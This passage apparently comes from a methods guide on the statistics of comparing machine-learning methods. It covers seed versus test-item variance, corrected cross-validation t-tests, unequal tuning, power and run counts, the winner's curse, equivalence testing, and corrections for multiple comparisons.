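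They therefore recommend randomizing as many sources of variation as possible across runs. The scores will be more widely scattered, but their average will be more reliable because fewer chance effects are common to all the runs.

### Better on this test set, or better on new data?

In most benchmarks, all methods face the same test examples, or items. This raises the question of whether a result would hold for other items of the same kind. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, use a model with two levels of randomness, seeds and items. With a shared test set T, the score of run s of method g is

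$$x_{g,s} = \mu_g + a_{g,s} + c(T) + d_g(T) + \varepsilon_{g,s}.$$

Here $\mu_g$ is method $g$'s expected score on data of this kind, and $a_{g,s}$ is the effect of the seed. $c(T)$ is positive if the test set happens to be easy for both methods, and $d_g(T)$ is positive if it suits method $g$ in particular. The last term is the remaining noise in the individual run.

When the group subtracts the average of method B from that of method A, c(T) cancels because both methods took the same test. With more and more runs, the seed effects and the remaining noise average out, which leaves

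$$(\mu_A - \mu_B) + d_A(T) - d_B(T).$$

We can therefore use a test over seeds to judge whether A is better than B *on this test set*. Whether A is better *on new data of the same kind* depends on $\mu_A - \mu_B$ alone. The two answers can differ, and more runs can't show whether they do, because $d_A(T) - d_B(T)$ is the same in every run and so adds nothing to the spread between runs.

For accuracy, this term is easy to estimate. For each test item, the group calculates the share of A's runs that classified it correctly, minus the share of B's runs that did. A's lead is the average of these differences. With enough runs, their standard deviation divided by √m is the standard error that comes from the choice of items. Suppose that in the cell from the previous section, where the new method led by 1.5 points, the test set has 1,000 items and the standard deviation is 0.25. The standard error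 is then 0.25/√1,000, or about 0.8 points. Even with unlimited runs, the 95% interval for the lead on new data would extend from about 0 to 3 points. The same calculation for worst-group accuracy uses only the items in that group, so its standard error is usually larger.

Which level matters more varies widely between datasets. Knopov and Shvai examined 1,000 runs of a small network on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and 25 versions of BERT, each pretrained separately, on three language tasks. In the following table, the standard deviations are in percentage points, and the last column applies the formula √(p(1 − p)/m) to their average accuracies:

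| Dataset | Runs | Test items | Standard deviation between runs | Standard deviation from the choice of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| RTE | 25 | 277 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| SST-2 | 25 | 872 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| MNLI | 25 | 9,815 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Whether scores vary more with the run or with the choice of items depends on more than the number of items. RTE has by far the fewest items, yet its runs differ by more than the choice of items would explain, because training on it is unstable. MNLI has almost 10,000 items, but its runs agree so closely that the choice of items still contributes more. On SST-2, all 25 runs classified the same 82% of the items correctly, so their scores could differ only on the rest. The last column applies to a single method's score, and part of that uncertainty cancels when two methods are compared on the same items.

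A bootstrap can cover both levels by resampling runs and items together, using the same resampled items for both methods. Knopov and Shvai tested this in simulations with two equally good methods. When seed noise was large, 95% intervals from a bootstrap that resampled only the items contained the true difference about 53% of the time, however many runs there were. Resampling both levels raised this to 84% with two runs per method and to 94–95% with five to eight. When item noise dominated, the two-level intervals were too wide and contained the true difference 98–100% of the time.

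Neither method can correct for the choice of the benchmark itself, since only further datasets can show whether a lead extends beyond it.

### Why recent studies disagree about the larger source

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found that scores varied more between repeated training runs than with any change of data or training recipe that they had measured. They fine-tuned (trained further) a language model with 35 billion parameters three times to reason in Greek, using a different seed each time. The average scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Their range of 7.7 points is about twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points that the paper gives for a test of this size.

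Three runs give little information about how large this noise usually is. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The scores also look more like the result of an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. In the low-scoring run, the model did not give its answer in the requested form on 41% of the items, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. Still, the result led the researchers to withdraw five conclusions they had already written down from single runs.

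Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *VANTAGE-Bench*, which tests how well models interpret footage from fixed cameras, such as those in warehouses and on roads. They ran one model three times with different seeds, and the standard deviation was below 0.5 points on all five tasks they checked. The 95% intervals for the choice of items were much wider, with typical half-widths ranging from 1 point on a task with 3,276 items to 7.5 points on one with 163. They conclude that item sampling is the main source of uncertainty.

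The two studies disagree mainly because they repeated different things. Kirouane and Petrocheilos retrained the model, while Bhat and colleagues re-evaluated the same trained model with settings that make it always choose the most probable next word, so changing the seed had almost no effect. Their result is useful for choosing between finished models, but it doesn't show how much a score would change if the developers retrained the model, which is what matters when comparing training algorithms.

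*ReasonBENCH* (2025) also repeated evaluations without retraining. Repeats explained only 0.6% of the variance in a comparison of models and 1.2% in a comparison of reasoning strategies, while item difficulty and interactions between systems, benchmarks and items explained far more. However, these are shares of the variance of results on individual items, and a small share can still be a large part of the uncertainty of a benchmark score, which averages over many items. For example, if right-or-wrong answers have a variance of 0.2, a shift that affects a whole run and makes up 1% of this variance has a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points. Averaging over 1,000 items reduces the item noise to 1.4 points but does not reduce the shift.

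Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated both the evaluation and the training of sparse autoencoders, small networks used to split a language model's internal activity into separate features. When Chanin evaluated one trained autoencoder five times, the strictest version of a common metric called sparse probing averaged 0.722, with a standard deviation of only 0.009. Chanin then trained four similar variants with three seeds each. On the same metric, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds. Only 7 of the 34 metrics clearly distinguished differences between the variants from noise. A metric can thus be highly repeatable for one trained model and still be useless for choosing between training methods from one run of each.

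Even among studies that retrain, the amount of seed noise depends on the benchmark, so a standard deviation from one benchmark is a poor guide to the noise on another. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) analyses eight versions of a 410-million-parameter language model trained with different seeds. The versions disagreed most on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge, multiple-choice tests whose wrong options resemble the right one, so a slight change in the model can flip its choice. On three other tests, including MMLU, the answers hardly changed between seeds.

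### Cross-validation folds are not independent runs

Cross-validation is one way to vary the training and test samples. In the ten-fold version, researchers divide a dataset into ten parts and train ten times, each time testing on a different part. Another version repeatedly splits the dataset at random into training and test examples. Researchers can mistake the scores from either version for those of independent runs and apply a paired t-test to them.

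However, the scores are not independent. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their examples. With repeated random splits, the test sets overlap too. Bonyadi and colleagues used fifty such splits per dataset. An unusual group of examples can therefore affect many scores. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, found that a paired t-test on random splits had a very high false positive rate and concluded that researchers should never use it. With ten-fold cross-validation, the rate was lower but still somewhat too high.

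The formula for a shared hyperparameter search applies here too, with ρ as the correlation between the results of two splits. For K splits, the variance of the average is v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K). The observed variance s² is too small because it leaves out what the splits share, and its expected value is v(1 − ρ). Dividing one by the other shows that the variance of the average is

$$\left(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)s^2$$

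instead of s²/K. The data from one experiment do not reveal ρ. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed using the share of examples in the test set as an approximation. With $n_{\text{train}}$ training examples and $n_{\text{test}}$ test examples, the corrected paired t-test is then

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\left(\dfrac{1}{K} + \dfrac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)s_d^2}}.$$

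With 100 random splits and 20% of the examples in the test set, the corrected test multiplies $s_d^2$ by 0.26 instead of 0.01, so the standard error is about five times as large as in the ordinary test. With ten-fold cross-validation, it is about 1.45 times as large. Without the correction, researchers could make almost any difference significant by drawing more splits of the same data.

The approximation suggests that using many splits helps little. With 20% of the data in the test set, even unlimited splits would improve precision only as much as a test set five times larger. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, measured the improvement on large datasets, where they could set aside enough examples to know each model's accuracy almost exactly. On real data, 20 splits improved precision as much as having up to about 11 times as many test examples. In simulations,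 200 splits were equivalent to about 5 times as many test examples for ridge regression, a stable method, and 15 times as many for a method whose models vary more from one training set to the next. Their measure includes the noise from testing but not differences in the trained models' true quality, so it does not directly replace the correction for a significance test.

Eve and colleagues also explain why new seeds on a fixed split cannot do the same. Part of the error in a score comes from which examples are in the test set, and any model trained on that split would share it. Another part depends on which of those examples each run gets wrong. Repeated runs average out only the second part, and if the algorithm has no randomness, they average out neither.

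More precise averages do not always give more significant results. In the same study, repeated splits often ranked two algorithms correctly, but a significance test within a single cross-validation detected the difference far less often, and adding splits did not change this. Nadeau and Bengio had shown that none of the usual types of formula gives an unbiased estimate of the variance, so a test on a single dataset always relies on some assumption about ρ.

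The study also gives an example in which one method wins most individual runs but another has the higher average. On Yelp reviews, BERT had a slightly higher average accuracy than XLM-RoBERTa, but XLM-RoBERTa won roughly 70% to 85% of evaluations that used a single split. XLM-RoBERTa sometimes failed badly, which lowered its average. Averaging over 20 splits put BERT first in 56% of cases, compared with 24% for a single split. A group that trains each method only a few times may not see such failures.

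### Unequal tuning favours the new method

When a group tunes every method equally, luck in the search can help either side, but tuning its own method more thoroughly biases the comparison in that method's favor. Suppose the scores of different hyperparameter settings follow the same normal distribution for both methods, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 5 settings is on average 1.2 points above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.2 points above it. A group that tries 50 settings for its own method and 5 for the baseline therefore starts with an advantage of about one point. If the higher-scoring settings really are better, the advantage will persist across new seeds, and enough runs will make it significant. A significant result then correctly shows that the two tuned systems differ, but the difference comes from the unequal search.

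Eve and colleagues treat tuning as part of the learning algorithm, as long as it uses only training data, and compare whole procedures. The comparison is fair only if each method is tuned with similar effort. A paper also has to describe how each method was tuned, because the result does not apply to the same algorithm tuned differently.

The best-known example of this problem is from domain generalisation, where a model must work on a kind of data absent from its training data, such as sketches when it has seen only photographs and paintings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared a range of the many specialised training methods proposed for this purpose with ordinary training on seven datasets. They gave every method the same network, the same data augmentation and a random search of the same size, and repeated the whole procedure, including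 the search, three times. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. They also argued that a domain generalisation method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters, since the most convenient rule, picking the settings that do best on the new kind of data, uses information the model is not supposed to have.

Bouthillier and colleagues list similar cases in which a more careful comparison changed the conclusions. The cases come from research on recommender systems, metric learning (training a model to judge similarity) and methods that remove unneeded parts of a network.

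More recently, several papers claimed that new optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, carefully tuned ten optimizers at four model sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Many of the new optimizers had a smaller advantage over a well-tuned AdamW than claimed, and it shrank as the models grew, to about 1.1 times AdamW's speed at the largest size. They also found that the best hyperparameters for one optimizer can be poor for another. Giving every method the same settings therefore favours whichever method those settings suit.

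## How many runs does a comparison need?

A fair comparison can still miss a true difference if it has too few runs. A group can estimate the number it needs from four quantities: the smallest difference worth detecting (Δ), the standard deviation between runs (σ), the significance threshold (α) and the power it wants (1 − β). With n runs per method, the difference between two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The test reaches the chosen power if Δ is about $z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta}$ standard errors, where the z-values are points on the normal distribution. Solving for n gives

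$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

For a two-sided 5% threshold and 80% power, the z-values are 1.96 and 0.84, so n ≈ 15.7 σ²/Δ². Detecting half the difference takes four times as many runs.

### Power with five runs

In the example cell used earlier, both methods had a standard deviation of about one point. Suppose the new method's true gain is also one point, or one standard deviation. The formula gives 16 runs per method, but it assumes σ is known. A t-test has to estimate σ from the same runs, so it needs 17. With five runs per method, the t-test detects the gain only 29% of the time.

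| True gain, in standard deviations | Power with five runs per method | Runs per method for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 64 |
| 1 | 29% | 17 |
| 2 | 79% | 6 |

A method with a true gain of one standard deviation in all 48 cells of the invented table would therefore get about 14 marks on average. Training every method 17 times on every dataset would raise the total from 150 runs to 510.

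Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies the same formula to language models trained by reinforcement learning. The standard deviation between seeds was about five percentage points, so detecting a gain of five points takes about 16 runs per method, a gain of three points about 44, and a gain of two points about 99. Verma notes that many published gains in this field are about two points and come from one to three seeds.

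These counts depend heavily on the benchmark, because n grows with the square of σ. For the 25 BERT models in the previous section, the standard deviation between runs was 0.5 points on SST-2 and 6.1 on RTE. Detecting a one-point gain would take about 5 runs per method on SST-2 and about 580 on RTE.

Reducing noise can take less compute than adding runs. In one of Verma's experiments, storing the model's parameters in a compact 4-bit format cut the standard deviation to about a third, which lowered the required number of runs from 56 to about 7. The result then applies only to training in that format, which other researchers may not use.

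Pairing can also reduce the noise. For paired runs, the formula becomes

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,V}{\Delta^2},$$

where V is the variance of the differences within pairs. In the example cell, V was 0.715, so detecting a one-point gain would take about eight pairs once the t-test's correction is included. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents that learn to act in simulated grid worlds, splits V into three parts:

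$$V = \sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_m n_r}.$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of test maps and $n_r$ is the number of times each agent attempts each map. The second part exists because some seeds do unusually well on particular maps, and the third because an agent's actions are partly random. More maps and attempts shrink these two parts, but only more training runs shrink the first.

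### Estimating the spread from a pilot

The formula requires an estimate of σ before the experiment. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests getting one from a pilot of about ten seeds, then calculating the number of runs from the smallest improvement the researchers would care about.

Colas and colleagues did such a calculation for the two versions of DDPG that explored differently. They used five runs of each version to estimate the chance of missing a difference as large as the one they observed. For a one-sided test, they estimated a 51% chance with five runs per version and a 19% chance with ten. For the two-sided test they ran, the chances are about 63% and 30%.

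A small pilot tends to make the main experiment too small. With five runs, the estimated standard deviation is on average 6% too low, and Colas and colleagues show that a 40% underestimate is plausible. In their example, this error reduces the calculated number of runs from 17 to 7. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs and a main experiment larger than the formula gives, but 20 runs is more than most papers use for a whole comparison. The gap observed in the pilot is also a poor choice for Δ, since researchers are more likely to continue with a method if its pilot went unusually well.

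Researchers should fix the number of runs before they see any results. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* shows why they are tempted to change it later. In its noisiest setting, a test with five seeds found no significant difference and had an estimated power of 0.33. By resampling those five seeds, the paper estimated that power would rise to 0.69 with ten seeds and 0.84 with fifteen. With fifteen seeds, the test found a significant difference from every baseline (p < 0.002).

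Adding runs after a disappointing result raises the false positive rate. If a group tests after 5, 10 and 15 runs and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the rate is about 11% instead of 5%. The p-values in *Procedural Adversarial Learning* are low enough that added runs are unlikely to explain its result. *Memory or a Clock?* avoided the problem by specifying all 30 seeds in a plan written before any run started.

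### Significant gains are exaggerated

Low power also distorts the differences that a test does detect. With five runs per method and equal spreads, a t-test marks a cell when

$$\frac{|\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2|}{s\sqrt{2/5}} > 2.31, \quad\text{or}\quad |\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2| > 1.46\,s.$$

A true gain of one standard deviation is below this limit, so the cell gets a mark only if the observed gap happens to be at least 1.46 times the observed standard deviation, s. When s is too low, a smaller gap in points is enough. Still, for normally distributed scores, about 96% of marked cells would show a gap larger than the true gain, and the average gap among them would be 1.66 times the true gain. With 17 runs per method, the average would be only about 1.1 times the true gain.

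Statistically significant results tend to overstate the true effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse. The average factor by which they overstate it is the exaggeration ratio. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), on randomised clinical trials, shows that this ratio depends only on the power and falls as power rises. At a power of 0.13, which the paper gives as the median, the ratio is about 2.9.

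*Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) describes a related mistake that researchers can make, which is to be especially impressed by a significant result from a small study because it was hard to obtain. In the paper's example, the true effect is 0.20 standard deviations and the power is 13%, so no estimate below 0.49 can be significant.

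At very low power, a significant result can favour the worse method. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) finds that, in comparisons of language-processing models, this risk grows as test sets and true differences get smaller. Using few runs creates the same risk. If the true gain is 0.2 standard deviations, five runs per method give a significant result about 6% of the time, and about a fifth of those results favour the worse method.

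Confidence intervals do not fully solve the problem if readers look only at the significant ones. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) shows that when power is below 50%, the 95% intervals of significant results contain the true effect less than 95% of the time. According to the paper, a stricter threshold can also make significant results exaggerate the effect more. With five runs per method, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the smallest significant gap from 1.46 to 2.12 standard deviations and reduces the power to detect a true gain of one standard deviation from 29% to about 10%.

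Selecting cells by their p-values causes the bias, so averaging over all the cells of a table, marked and unmarked, avoids it.

### Other rules for declaring a winner

Many papers use no test and call a method better if its score is sufficiently higher. Bouthillier and colleagues compared this practice with their own rule, which is based on the probability of outperforming. This is the probability that a run of method A scores higher than a run of method B when all sources of variation differ between runs.

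They simulated scores with the variances they had measured on their five tasks. The two simpler rules required a lead of about two standard deviations, which matched the average improvement in published results. They counted a true difference as meaningful if A's probability of outperforming B was at least 0.75. The approximate error rates were:

| Rule | Runs per method | False positives | Meaningful differences missed |
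|---|---|---|---|
| Compare single runs | 1 | 10% | 75% |
| Compare averages, with a fixed threshold | 50 | below 5% | 90% |
| Probability of outperforming | 50 | 5% | 30% |

The two-standard-deviation threshold makes averaging 50 runs appear worse than using one. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a 0.75 probability that one method outscores the other in a single run of each corresponds to a true lead of 0.95 standard deviations. An accurate average will show a lead below the threshold, so the rule will reject it. Single runs sometimes exceed the threshold by luck.

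Bouthillier and colleagues make the same point about the threshold and note that a t-test's threshold depends on the variance and the number of runs. With 50 independent runs per method, a t-test would detect a lead of 0.95 standard deviations more than 99% of the time. The simulation is therefore strong evidence against fixed thresholds, but it does not show that their rule is better than a t-test. The rule's advantage is that it also tests whether a difference is large enough to matter.

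To apply the test, researchers match the runs of methods A and B in pairs, calculate the share of pairs that A wins, and compute a bootstrap interval for this share. A counts as better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75. The second condition requires only that the data do not rule out A winning 75% of the time, which is weaker than requiring evidence that it does.

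Bouthillier and colleagues calculate that the rule needs 29 runs per method for a one-sided 5% threshold and 95% power. The same formula gives 17 runs for 80% power. With five pairs, A passes only if it wins all five, since the interval for four wins out of five extends down to 0.4. A method that truly wins 75% of pairs would win all five 24% of the time. Five wins also give an interval from 1 to 1, which wrongly suggests that A would never lose.

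### Showing that two methods perform equally well

If a true gain of one standard deviation goes undetected 71% of the time, a blank cell is weak evidence that two methods are equal. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) trains each model with three seeds and calls a difference significant if it exceeds two pooled standard deviations. It acknowledges that three seeds can rule out a large effect but not a small one. Even the claim about large effects is generous, because a true difference of exactly two standard deviations would exceed the threshold only about half the time.

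An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researchers first choose a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the methods differ by at least δ, and rejecting it shows that they are equivalent within that margin. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests. With an observed difference $\hat\Delta$ and standard error SE, the statistics are

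$$T_- = \frac{\hat\Delta + \delta}{\text{SE}}, \qquad T_+ = \frac{\hat\Delta - \delta}{\text{SE}}.$$

A high enough $T_-$ shows that the difference is above −δ, and a low enough $T_+$ shows that it is below δ. The methods count as equivalent if both tests are significant at the 5% level, which happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% on one side.

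With five runs per method, this interval extends about 1.18 observed standard deviations to each side. If the observed standard deviation is one point, the test cannot establish equivalence within one point, even if the two averages are identical.

Knopov and Shvai applied the test to two ways of training a joint energy-based model, a classifier that also learns which images are likely. The metric was AUROC, here the probability that the model ranks a random image of an unfamiliar kind as more unusual than a random familiar one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Knopov had trained each method twice, and the scores averaged 0.7022 and 0.7079. The difference of less than 0.006 was within the margin of 0.01, but the test gave p = 0.33, with a 90% interval from −0.032 to 0.043.

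The result had been almost inevitable. Simulations with the same spread between runs showed that two runs per method would establish equivalence only about 3% of the time. For two methods with no true difference, Knopov and Shvai derive the required number of runs as

$$n \ge \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{(1+\pi)/2})^2}{\delta^2},$$

where π is the desired power and σ² the variance of a method's scores between runs. With a correction for small samples, the formula gives 12 runs per method for 80% power. A margin of 0.005 would take 45 runs. The assumption of no true difference is the most favourable one. If the true difference were the observed 0.0056, 12 runs would have a power of only 36%, and reaching 80% would take about 42.

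All these counts rely on a standard deviation estimated from only two runs of each method. Knopov and Shvai calculate that, with this uncertainty, the required number could be anywhere from 4 to several thousand, and they describe 12 as an order-of-magnitude estimate. They recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method, but found that this was not enough by itself. When they repeatedly drew pilots of five from 1,000 runs of the same network, the resulting experiments established equivalence 60% to 66% of the time instead of the intended 80%. Replacing the pilot's variance with the upper limit of an 80% confidence bound raised this to 78% to 80%, but required about one and a half times as many runs.

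Their other comparisons show that a difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the one-point equivalence margin. On the language task MNLI, two learning rates differed by 0.40 points over 25 matched pairs of runs, with a 90% interval from 0.28 to 0.52, which excludes zero and is well below one point. On SST-2, the interval ran from 0.67 to 1.01 points and just crossed the margin.

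For small networks on CIFAR-10, ten pairs of runs were enough to show that two optimizers were equivalent within one point. Only 4% of the subsets of two pairs from these ten, and 7% of the subsets of five, would have given the same conclusion.

The test can also wrongly indicate equivalence if a method occasionally fails badly. If 5% of a method's runs fail, there is a 77% chance that five runs will include no failures, and the average and spread will then look better than they should. Knopov and Shvai advise checking the individual scores, although a few successful runs cannot rule out rare failures.

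The choice of margin matters as much as the number of runs, because any two methods are equivalent if the margin is wide enough. Knopov and Shvai argue that the margin should be based on the practical decision at stake and set before the experiment, though they acknowledge that Knopov chose the 0.01 margin only when analysing the results. A claim that a method does not reduce average accuracy needs only the test against −δ, because a gain would not contradict the claim.

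### When training is too expensive to repeat

Many studies of large models cannot run each method seventeen times. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used about 1.07 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text in one set of experiments on models with three billion parameters, so it trained most configurations once. Doing fewer runs is reasonable when training is expensive, but the results are still less precise. Realistically, researchers can either limit their claims to large differences or get information about the noise from another source.

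A few runs are enough to detect a large difference. With three runs per method, a t-test has 80% power for a true difference of about three standard deviations. If the runs form three true pairs, the average difference must exceed about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the differences to be significant. For its comparisons with three pairs, *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) reports confidence intervals, which show how much uncertainty remains.

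A comparison of single runs can't show how much scores vary between seeds. If researchers know the standard deviation across seeds, σ, from earlier work, a gap between two single runs is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds about 2.8σ, and the true difference must be about 4σ for the test to have 80% power. *Signal and Noise* (2025) considers seed noise too expensive to measure for large language models and proposes measuring how much the score varies over the last few saved versions, or checkpoints, of a single run. This requires only one training run, but a lucky initialisation could raise all of those scores together. Verma therefore warns against using the variation between checkpoints to calculate how many seeds a claim needs.

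Another option is to repeat only the most important comparison. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining* trained two additional seeds per method for the configuration on which its conclusions relied most. The main effect on benchmark scores held up, but a gain in recalling text word for word appeared in only two of the three seeds. For that claim, the paper relies on consistent gains across other configurations. This configuration was chosen partly because it had shown the largest gain for one of the methods, so the original run probably overstates that gain (the winner's curse). The two new seeds alone would give a fairer estimate.

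In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) proposed a change to the Transformer, the standard design for language models. They trained one model per method at each of five sizes, from 53 million to 1.678 billion parameters. They also repeated a smaller version of the experiment with three seeds, using 131 million parameters and half the usual training data, and found a significant improvement over all three alternatives (p < 0.005, one-sided).

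This test gives no direct evidence about the largest model, where both the gain and the noise could be different. But the single runs add some evidence, because the new design had a lower prediction error than the standard one at all five sizes, and its lead grew from 0.042 to 0.068. If the two designs were equally good and each size were an independent coin toss, the new one would win all five with a probability of 1/32. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the new design has a lower error than of exactly how much lower it is for any one model.

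Researchers who test several changes at once can also use each run in more than one comparison. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained small language models in 16 configurations that switched design choices on or off in different combinations, with two seeds each. To estimate the effect of one choice, the study compares the 16 runs that include it with the 16 that do not, so every run contributes to every estimate. The drawback is that each estimate can also include the joint effect of four other choices.

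The study also pooled its noise estimate across configurations, assuming the same spread in each, and ran one configuration five times, which gave it 19 degrees of freedom. A t-test on two configurations with two runs each has only 2 degrees of freedom, so t must exceed 4.30 for significance, compared with 2.09 at 19 degrees of freedom. After correcting for 15 comparisons, the study could detect effects larger than 0.0043 nats, a unit of prediction error, when the standard deviation between runs was 0.0036.

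## What happens when dozens of cells are tested at once?

A threshold of 0.05 limits the risk of a false positive to 5% in a single cell, but the invented table has 48 cells. If the new method were exactly as good as every baseline on every dataset and metric, the tests would still mark 48 × 0.05 = 2.4 cells as significant on average, and 1.2 of these would favour the new method. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁸ = 91%, and the chance of at least one in favour of the new method would be 1 − 0.975⁴⁸ = 70%.

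### One lucky set of runs can fill a row

The tests are not independent. Suppose that the table has a row for each dataset and metric and a column for each baseline, which gives 12 rows of four cells. All four cells in a row use the same five runs of the new method. If $\bar{X}$ is the new method's average and $\bar{B}_1$ and $\bar{B}_2$ are the averages of two baselines, the two leads have the correlation

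$$\mathrm{Corr}(\bar{X}-\bar{B}_1,\ \bar{X}-\bar{B}_2) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\bar{X})}{\mathrm{Var}(\bar{X})+\mathrm{Var}(\bar{B})},$$

provided that both baselines have the same variance. If the new method has that variance too, the correlation is 0.5. If its standard deviation is twice as large, the correlation rises to 0.8.

The following table shows the effect of a correlation of 0.5 within rows when no method is better than any other. It assumes that scores are normally distributed with a known spread and that the two metrics are unrelated.

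| | Independent tests | Shared runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of false marks | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| At least one false mark | 91% | 87% |
| At least one in favour of the new method | 70% | 62% |
| Five or more in favour of the new method | 0.7% | 2.5% |

Shared runs leave the average number of false marks unchanged but make them cluster. If luck has produced a favourable mark against one baseline, a second baseline in the same row has an 18% chance of getting one too, instead of the 2.5% it would have if the tests were independent. All four cells of a row get favourable false marks about once in 1,300 rows, instead of once in 2.6 million. Four favourable marks in one row are therefore weaker evidence than four on different datasets.

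False positives cluster more when metrics are more strongly correlated. In *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, Schultzberg (2026) simulated experiments with eight metrics and no true effects. At least one metric was significant in 34% of experiments when the metrics were uncorrelated, and in 8.9% when their correlation was 0.95. The average number of false positives per experiment is 0.4 in both cases, so the smaller share of experiments with false positives must have more of them per experiment.

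### Four ways to correct

Suppose the new method leads the strongest baseline in all 12 cells that compare the two, with the p-values below. Seven are under 0.05. The table's other columns show the threshold each p-value has to meet under three common corrections.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.0042 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 |
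| 3 | 0.0045 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0042 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.0042 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 |
| 6 | 0.034 | 0.0042 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 |
| 7 | 0.042 | 0.0042 | 0.0083 | 0.0292 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.0042 | 0.0100 | 0.0333 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.0042 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.0042 | 0.0167 | 0.0417 |
| 11 | 0.52 | 0.0042 | 0.0250 | 0.0458 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 0.0042 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
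| Marks | 7 uncorrected | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The **Bonferroni** correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. It controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among the tests it covers (the family). With 12 tests and a threshold of 0.05, each test has at most a 0.05/12 chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one false positive is at most the sum of these, 0.05. This holds however the tests are correlated.

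**Holm's method** controls the same error rate and never marks fewer cells. It goes through the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with α/(m − k + 1), and stops at the first failure. In the example it stops at 0.012, which exceeds 0.0056. The limits can rise without pushing the error rate above α. If m₀ cells have no true difference, the procedure has marked at most m − m₀ others when it reaches the first of these, so the limit there is at most α/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ p-values falls below α/m₀ is at most α.

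**Benjamini-Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the marked cells. It finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most kα/m and marks every cell up to that rank. The limit is kα/m because a threshold t produces at most mt false marks on average, so if k cells pass, the estimated share of false marks is mt/k. With t = 0.012, four cells pass and the estimate is 12 × 0.012/4 = 3.6%. With t = 0.042, seven pass and the estimate is 7.2%, which is above α = 5%. The fifth p-value, 0.021, exceeds its limit by less than 0.0002.

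This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. The stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli version works under any dependence but would leave only one mark in the example.

A 5% false discovery rate can allow more than a 5% chance of at least one false mark. In Schultzberg's simulations with one true effect among 10, 100 or 1,000 tests, Benjamini-Hochberg produced at least one false mark in 8.8% to 9.6% of cases. The true effect nearly always ranks first, which doubles the p-value limit for the next cell. Any false mark is then usually one of two marks, so a chance of almost 10% gives an average false share of about 5%.

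**Resampling the largest statistic** uses the correlations that Bonferroni and Holm ignore. On each dataset, a computer shuffles the 25 runs among the five methods, keeping each run's two scores together. It recalculates all 48 t-statistics and records the largest, ignoring signs. After thousands of shuffles, a cell gets a mark if its real statistic, also ignoring sign, exceeds the recorded value in at least 95% of the shuffles. This simple version assumes that runs of equally good methods are interchangeable, so the methods' scores must also have the same spread. Its guarantee holds when all five methods are equal, but can fail for one baseline if others differ. The Romano-Wolf procedure avoids this problem by bootstrapping each method's scores around their own average. Like Holm, it relaxes the limit after each mark.

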